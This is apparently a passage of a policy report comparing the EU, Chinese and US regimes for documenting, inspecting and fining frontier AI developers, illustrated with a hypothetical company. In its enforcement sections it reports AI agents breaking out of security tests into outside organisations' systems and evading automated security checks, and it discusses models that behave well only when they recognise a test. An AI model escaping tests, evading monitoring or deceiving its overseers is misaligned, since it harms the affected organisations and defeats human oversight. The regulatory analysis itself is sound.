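The summaries are still hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident, and OpenAI had put its summary in a general help page about the AI Act. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models for which the lab could find no summary, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some of these summaries may exist on pages that nobody has found yet, but an illustrator trying to enforce her copyright gains little from a summary she can't find.

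### Extra documents for systemic-risk models

Larkfield's model is above 10^25 FLOP, so the company also needs the third chapter of the Code of Practice, on safety and security. This chapter requires two main documents, which signatories must send to the AI Office without waiting for a request.

The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages severe risks across all its systemic-risk models. The Code names four such risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, Larkfield must define levels of risk, say which it considers acceptable and describe the safeguards it will add as a model reaches a higher level. It must also estimate when its models will reach levels they have not reached yet. Larkfield must send the AI Office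 the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it.

The Framework must also say who is responsible for what. According to the European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. At Larkfield, a board committee might oversee risk while the head of research owns the risks of each new model. A chief risk officer could do the monitoring, and an internal auditor could provide the assurance. All of them need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

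This is partly the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan want. If Larkfield's managers quietly abolished their safety committee, the Framework would no longer be accurate, and the company would have to correct it or break its commitments. But the requirement to have a Framework still depends on a company's models. If they all stay below the threshold and none is designated, the company needs no Framework, however badly it is run.

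The Model Report applies the Framework to one model. Larkfield must describe how it built the model, how the model behaves and how people are expected to use it, and then justify releasing it. The report includes the results of the company's tests and any reports from outside evaluators, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These examples let officials judge whether a test was hard enough. They are also sensitive, because a transcript in which the model explains a step in making a toxin threatens public security as well as Larkfield's business.

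A company should give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore receive the full reasons for a release when the model already has millions of users, and the Code does not require the company to wait for approval. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report at least every six months.

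The public sees less than regulators do, because signatories publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries can leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken the signatories' safeguards.

### Open models and companies outside the Code

Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from its first two duties, which are to document the model for authorities and to provide information to downstream companies. To qualify, developers must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption makes some sense, because a downstream company can examine such a model directly. But nobody can tell from the weights where the training data came from, so the developer must still publish the summary of training content and have a copyright policy.

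Systemic-risk models get no exemption. If Larkfield released its weights under a free licence tomorrow, it would owe exactly the same paperwork as before.

Euronews reported in August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic but no Chinese developers. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation.

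Refusing to sign the Code does not remove any duty in the Act. Meta and xAI must show the Commission by other "adequate means" that they comply, which may be more work than filling in a standard form. Meta rejected the Code but still appears in Maynard's count of completed summaries, because the law requires a summary from both signatories and non-signatories.

### What companies file in China

China makes companies submit documents before or shortly after they start offering certain services to the public. The main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also regulates online content. Its rules cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which describes almost any popular chatbot.

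The older of China's two filings covers algorithms. Since March 2022, a company with a covered recommendation service, such as a video app that picks the next clip, has had to file through a national online system within ten working days of launch. It submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety, and a text for publication. The Cyberspace Administration then publishes an entry with a filing number and a short account of how the algorithm works. The self-assessment stays confidential. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended this filing to software that generates text, images, audio or video.

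The second filing began with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. It is much more demanding than the first and works as a form of approval. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews the application before the national office does. The file includes a safety assessment, the terms of service, the rules workers followed when labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

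China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the assessment in a 2024 technical document. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from content that undermines "core socialist values" to discrimination and violations of privacy. Its staff must check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. They must also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must pass. The EU's form has no pass marks of this kind.

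The public learns very little from the second filing. The Cyberspace Administration lists the service, the company, its location and the date of filing. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and has grown since. A company that only connects its product to a model that has already gone through the process can use a simpler local registration.

These rules apply to the service, although much of the examination concerns the model's answers and training data. A Chinese Larkfield that trained a model and used it only for its own research would not have to file, however powerful the model, because the Interim Measures exempt companies that do not offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Training compute does not affect who must file, so even a small model needs approval if it runs a popular chatbot. China therefore shares the EU's difficulty with unreleased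 prototypes. Its officials are also looking mainly for forbidden content, which reveals little about whether a model can break into another company's computers.

### What developers publish without being asked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much of this information would be public anyway. The 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, has 34 questions about the resources behind a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. The team asked companies to report on their own practices. For six of the 13 companies scored, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team had to gather the information itself, with some help from an AI agent.

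According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Scores have fallen overall since 2024, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37, though IBM and Writer improved. Of the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025.

The 13 companies fall into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78 points, a middle group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averages 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15. Wan and colleagues suspect that the large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but see no benefit in a high one. If so, publicity alone will not lead them to disclose much more.

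The EU's form fills several of the gaps recorded in the index. The AI Office can ask for a model's number of parameters, training compute, training time and energy use, even from companies such as Google and OpenAI that publish no basic facts about their models. The form has no fields for what developers pay the people who label their data, how much water training consumes or who uses the finished model, all of which the index also covers.

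Companies that signed the Code score slightly higher than others, mostly because they publish more about matters such as their usage policies. This is weak evidence for the Code's effect, since these companies may have been more open before signing. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both run public chatbots in China, score 32 and 26, so any disclosures they have made to the Chinese authorities have evidently not made them open with the public.

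There is little public data on what this paperwork costs, but the length of the documents gives a rough idea. The recommended word counts in the Code's documentation form add up to about 3,000 words, and the template for the public summary is six pages long. A company that kept good records during training could probably complete both in a few weeks, including legal review. A company without good records would have to reconstruct where trillions of tokens came from, which may be impossible for an old model. For models released before August 2025, the Commission lets developers leave gaps in the summary if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to recover. The Model Report is likely to cost far more than either document, because Larkfield has to run the tests before it can describe them.

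## How the European Commission questions developers and inspects models

Before August 2026, the AI Office could have done little if Larkfield had invented every answer on its forms. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting largely through the AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, order changes and impose fines. Enforcement starts a year later for models already on the market before August 2025, according to the news site PPC Land (2026).

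According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, informal talks with developers remain the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the formal powers are for cases where talks aren't enough.

### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documentation it must already keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach. Its scientific panel can also prompt a request for information the panel needs for its own work. Each request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

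If officials suspect from Larkfield's Model Report that the company tested its model's hacking ability only on easy targets, they can ask for the complete tests and the logs. Larkfield may let its lawyers reply, but it stays responsible for what they write. It can also ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline. It can't simply withhold the logs as trade secrets, because Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets. The Act instead protects them by requiring officials to keep them confidential.

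If Larkfield did not answer, the Commission could send a second request and fine the company if it ignored that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Sending a second request before a fine seems to be the Commission's practice, not a right of developers, since the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and does not mention a second one.

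### When the Commission can examine a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. It may evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. On the second ground, it needs neither an earlier request for information nor any sign that the developer broke a rule.

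The developer of a smaller model can therefore largely protect itself from an inspection by answering questions fully, but Larkfield cannot because its model is above the systemic-risk threshold.

On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. If Larkfield's full logs showed that the hacking tests had been more demanding than they looked, the inquiry could end at that stage. Otherwise the Commission can demand access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

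That phrase left a lot open. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, fills in the details. Under Article 2, a decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. The access may include:

- an API;
- source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using the model;
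- every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and possibly more.

Inspectors can learn different things from each kind of access. Through an API, they can see whether Larkfield's model refuses to help with a cyberattack. With the weights, they could retrain a copy to remove the refusals and find out what it can do without them. Source code might show how Larkfield scored its own tests. With access to the servers, they could check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. Examining the system's state mid-answer might help them tell whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

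The Commission may also set minimum speeds, which matter in large tests. At one prompt a minute, a test with 100,000 prompts would take more than two months. Developers must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation.

Article 2 also lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. If Larkfield could read the inspectors' prompts, it could train the model to pass those particular tests without making it any safer. But logs also help a company find out who copied what, so without them Larkfield would have one less way to trace a leak of its weights from an inspector's computer. Because the Commission can restrict logging only as far as necessary, Larkfield might still be allowed to record, for example, how much data leaves its servers but not what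 the inspectors type.

### Who may inspect

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. Article 3 of the implementing regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. Experts have to declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper information security for as long as they serve.

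Under Article 4, the Commission normally finds experts through an open call and may keep a standing list of them. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure.

These conditions could be hard to satisfy. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Some of the qualified evaluators gained their experience by working with developers. METR and Redwood Research, for instance, analysed the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request. The regulation does not automatically exclude such organisations, because the Commission only has to take past contracts into account. If the Commission excluded everyone who had worked with a developer, it might have few people left who know how to test a frontier model.

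Larkfield may object to an expert, for instance because she used to advise a rival. But an objection alone justifies removing her only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that she does not meet the criteria. The Commission can also end an appointment if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert stops protecting confidential information adequately.

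### What changed after the draft

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments for four weeks. The table compares the draft, as PPC Land described it, with the final text.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What a decision demanding access must specify | Technical means, components and conditions | The same, plus tools and a time limit |
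| Employees' level of access | The Commission may demand all of it | The Commission may demand all of it and is not limited to it |
| Logging of the Commission's access | The developer may have to "disable and remove" it | The developer may have to disable it |
| Experts' earlier contracts | With the developer, over 12 months | With any developer, over at least 12 months |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |

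AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected on the day the draft appeared that tying the Commission's access to employees' access set an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". This is a fair point, because a company that lets hundreds of engineers copy its weights would have to give the Commission more access than one that lets only five people do so. AI & Partners proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead.

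The final text sets a looser limit, requiring access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and keeps the reference to employees. But the Commission added that access is not limited to what employees have, so a firm can no longer argue that inspectors may not see something because none of its own staff can. This makes the standard less dependent on each company's habits, though it widens access, whereas AI & Partners wanted to narrow it.

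The association also wanted a way to contest the terms of access before having to comply, and cited the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The implementing regulation has no special procedure for this. However, a recital of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections, which normally include a chance to comment before an authority makes a decision. Developers can also challenge a decision in the EU courts, but a case may take years, and winning it would not undo an inspection of the weights that had already taken place.

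### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to do three things, where this is necessary and appropriate:

- comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and training summaries, or with the duty of foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it;
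- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The power to order compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. So if Larkfield's safeguards against hacking were poor, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before ordering better ones, though it could fine Larkfield for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation. Oddly, the text does not require an evaluation before the Commission orders a model withdrawn, a much harsher step. A court would probably still ask why a milder measure would not have been enough.

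The AI Office may start with a structured dialogue here too. Larkfield could, for example, offer to repeat its hacking tests with outside evaluators and limit what its coding agent can do in the meantime. Christoph explains that the Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action, much as it settles competition cases.

Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning only that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. It therefore could not use these measures against a dangerous model whose developer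 appears to have followed every rule.

A developer would probably fight such a measure in court. None of the four articles on the Commission's powers mentions interim measures, and the developer could argue that a regulation about procedure cannot create a power to block a product. The Commission could reply that the power to withdraw a model would be of little use if the Commission could only use it too late.

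### Fines

*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at over €9 billion. He also notes that the EU's laws on data protection and online platforms allow higher fines, of up to 4% and 6% of turnover.

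The Commission can fine a developer that, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the Act's rules for models, mishandles a request for information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access (1% of turnover or €7.5 million), but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all of these violations. A lower maximum for refusing access would have given a company that had seriously broken the rules a reason to refuse an inspection and pay the smaller fine.

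Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages, though it can attach evidence in annexes. It can also see the Commission's file, subject to rules that protect other companies' secrets. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under the Code of Practice. It normally has five years from the infringement to act, and each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

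### The first requests

The first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (1 September 2026) seems to describe the same requests.

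Reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Virkkunen was more precise, telling Euractiv that over 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, but that only some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety. The Commission left out others because it had already been in close contact with them, so receiving no questions does not necessarily mean that a company worries the Commission less.

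The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission could identify these developers without an inspection.

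Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August, but in October she told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). No Chinese developer has signed the Code of Practice, so the Commission cannot count on Chinese firms for the reports that signatories send without a formal request.

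### Whether the Act covers the summer's incidents

A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about accidents during security tests before the accidents became public, according to an article carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and some of Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

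On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the information requests to these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a detailed account of that article, adds that the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match those of the August requests, so Euronews was probably describing those requests, which covered general practices.

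*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information about the incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, since it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to treat an agent as in service because it escaped from a test. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and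 affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell has the better argument about OpenAI's unreleased prototype, because breaking into a company that does business in the EU is not the same as placing a model on the market there. The comparison with a virus also does little to help the Commission, because laboratories have to follow safety rules before anything escapes, and the Act has no such rules for tests of unreleased models.

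The Commission has a stronger case for models that people in the EU could already use. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure, and a break-in during a test is evidence of how well they do that. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face breach, may be one of these models, depending on when OpenAI released it in the EU. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for any information it needs to assess compliance. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to refuse to answer questions about its security, even if the Commission could not fine it for the breach.

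### No evaluation so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the Act. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, and according to Uuk's summary, the Board discussed other matters at its meeting on 18 November. The Commission could have started something confidentially, but its new questions in November suggest that it was still collecting information.

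If the answers are inadequate, the Commission will have one of the two grounds for an evaluation. The scientific panel could supply the other with a formal alert. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's members met Virkkunen in October and warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. An alert on either subject would give the AI Office a reason to inspect a systemic-risk model without waiting for more documents.

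In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. Their co-signatories included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build its ability to check claims about training compute and test results. The implementing regulation already gives the Commission the legal means to do this, since inspectors with access to Larkfield's servers and code could check much of what it reports.

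The Commission may not have enough people. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that just over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff worked in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

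## Reports to US states and federal review before release

American regulation of frontier models relies on written reports to a few states and on access that companies give the federal government by agreement. It has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to order a developer to give it access to a model's weights and source code.

### The first federal reports

President Biden's order of October 2023, the source of the 10^26 threshold, required companies training models above it to report their training plans to the federal government, along with who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the models do harm. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could secure military supplies. The act lets the government collect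 information from industry, but Biden's opponents thought this power did not extend to requiring regular reports on AI training.

The duty rested on a president's order, so a later president could end it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finished it.

### Three state laws

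California's SB 53 was the first state law to take up the idea. New York came next with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 although she thought it too broad and too vague. Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois followed in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires outside audits.

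| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one | Large developers publish one | Large developers publish one |
| Report on each new model | Published | Published | Published |
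| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for later violations |

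Larkfield's current model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is below the American threshold of 10^26. Suppose the company had revenue of $600 million last year and starts training a successor with four times as much compute, about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Under New York's definition, Larkfield becomes a frontier developer as soon as the training begins. It is also a "large" frontier developer, because its revenue is above $500 million. The recruitment firm and the maker of the hospital note-taker have no duties under New York's law, which doesn't cover companies that only use a model or build products on it.

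A large developer's main document is its safety framework. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York copied this requirement from California word for word. Larkfield must describe how it decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also cover the danger from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with its reasons for the change.

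All this resembles the Safety and Security Framework that Larkfield already sends to the EU's AI Office, and the company could probably use one text for both. But the EU's version is mainly for officials, while the company publishes the American one on its website.

For each new model, a small company must report only the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer, most of which customers would find out anyway. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. Larkfield can put all of this in the model card that it publishes at launch.

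Neither document has to include the model's size, its training compute or the sources of its training data, which California covers in a separate law, AB 2013. A company that believes it trained its model with fewer than 10^26 operations therefore doesn't have to file a compute figure, so the state has no figure to check.

### What New York sees and the public doesn't

Large developers in California and New York must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another schedule. If Larkfield's engineers work with the new model for half a year before its release, New York should receive two summaries during those months, whereas the EU's rules may require nothing about the model in that period. A state still learns less from a company's summary of its own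 assessment than it would from an inspection.

The table shows who can read what under New York's law.

| Information | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework and model reports | Everyone, apart from passages that the developer blacks out |
| Full text of those documents | The developer, which must keep it for five years |
| Names of large developers that have filed a disclosure statement | Everyone |
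| Summaries of risk from internal use | The new state office, and other agencies if it decides to share them |
| Incident reports | The same; the governor and legislative leaders get anonymised totals every year from 2028 |

The second row matters most for trade secrets. When Larkfield blacks out a passage, it must describe, where possible, what it removed and why. It does not automatically have to show the missing words to the state, though an EU official could ask for them.

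New York's disclosure statement is a kind of registration. Larkfield must file it before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years or when its ownership changes. It lists the company's names, offices and contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. Filing late or inaccurately can cost $1,000 a day, and the large developers together pay for the office that supervises them. The statement contains nothing about the company's models, but officials can use it to see whom to call and who controls the company, which they would otherwise have to work out for a start-up with investors abroad.

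The office can also write new rules, including ones that require more reports or publication, so New York's list of duties may grow without a new vote in the legislature. California's law gives its agency no such broad power.

### Which incidents count

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the definition is narrow. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York recognises four kinds:

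- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

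A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

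Under this definition, Larkfield would not have to report that a foreign government had copied its weights, as long as nobody got hurt. This is strange, because the laws require every framework to describe how weights are secured. A warning to the state is of little use after a stolen model has injured someone.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. California's law, which has nearly the same definition, was already in force. Nobody reported injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the only entry that might fit is the one on deception. OpenAI's agents did evade the company's automated security checks during a test of hacking skill, which is not obviously a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could still have argued that the episode showed no materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a law is meant to warn officials about models that slip out of control, reporting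 a case like this should not depend on how a lawyer reads "materially".

New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. A developer that works in all three states will in practice follow the shorter deadline everywhere.

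### Audits and fines

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Trade groups criticised it over liability, the standards auditors would use and its effects on open-source work.

The complaint about standards has some merit. According to Particle News, the bill's auditor verifies whether a company keeps its own safety commitments. If Larkfield promises to test before every release whether its model helps with biological weapons, the auditor should notice a skipped test. But if Larkfield promises only an occasional review by senior staff, it can pass the audit by holding one. The California and New York laws have the same weakness. They fine a company for breaking its own framework but set few minimum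 standards for what the framework must promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise Larkfield to promise less.

Publication partly counters this, since journalists and rivals can compare one company's promises with another's. The audit has not started yet, but it is the strongest check in the three laws because it requires an outsider to look at records inside the company, which neither publication nor the quarterly summaries do.

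The fines are small. New York's attorney general can seek up to $3 million for a repeated violation, which is 0.5% of Larkfield's revenue. Under the AI Act, Larkfield could face a fine of at least $18 million. Ordinary citizens cannot sue under New York's law.

Still, laws in three large states are enough to set the rules for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard", since frontier model developers will operate in these states as well as nationwide.

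### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and the Trump administration became interested in seeing such models early. A draft order from May would have given the government 90 days with a model. Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shortened this to 30 days. It sets up a review in four steps:

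1. Security agencies develop a classified set of tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
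4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model early, for instance to find weaknesses in the software of power grids or hospitals.

The trigger is a model's measured hacking ability, regardless of its size, which avoids the main fault of compute thresholds. However, outsiders can't work out which models qualify, whereas anyone with the formula for training compute can at least estimate whether a model meets a compute threshold. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

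Under Trump's order, companies that agree give the government access to the model itself, which is far more sensitive than the documents about a model that Biden's order obtained. Trump's order does not define "access", which could mean an account on Larkfield's servers with a high limit on prompts or a copy of the weights on a government computer. It also does not mention source code, training data or the developer's own test results. It requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the terms themselves to the framework. The agencies may share their own assessments with developers "as appropriate".

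The 30 days run before release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer than a month. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It therefore combines a review of models with Perault's recommended approach of punishing harmful uses.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public entirely. An online service cannot easily tell which of its customers are foreign, so an order to exclude foreigners can in effect require it to cut off everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

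Lutnick relied on export controls, laws that keep sensitive goods and technology from other countries. A Harvard Law Review essay on executive power calls this a strained use of the law. Export rules can treat showing technology to a foreigner as an export. But here the foreigners would only have had potential access to answers the model had not yet written, and the department's own export bureau has said potential access does not count as an export. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden administration rule that Trump's officials rescinded in May 2025.

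Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary. The apparent cause was a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, rather than a formal test or agreed threshold. The government already had bad relations with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether the government was worried about safety or retaliating against the company.

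On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only. It had not planned to limit access but did so at the White House's request, according to Politico's reporting in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Before the launch, OpenAI showed the government its plans and what the model could do, and told officials which partners were taking part. A list of favoured customers is also a business secret, and no EU form requires one. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) noted. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch.

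### A framework that nobody outside may read

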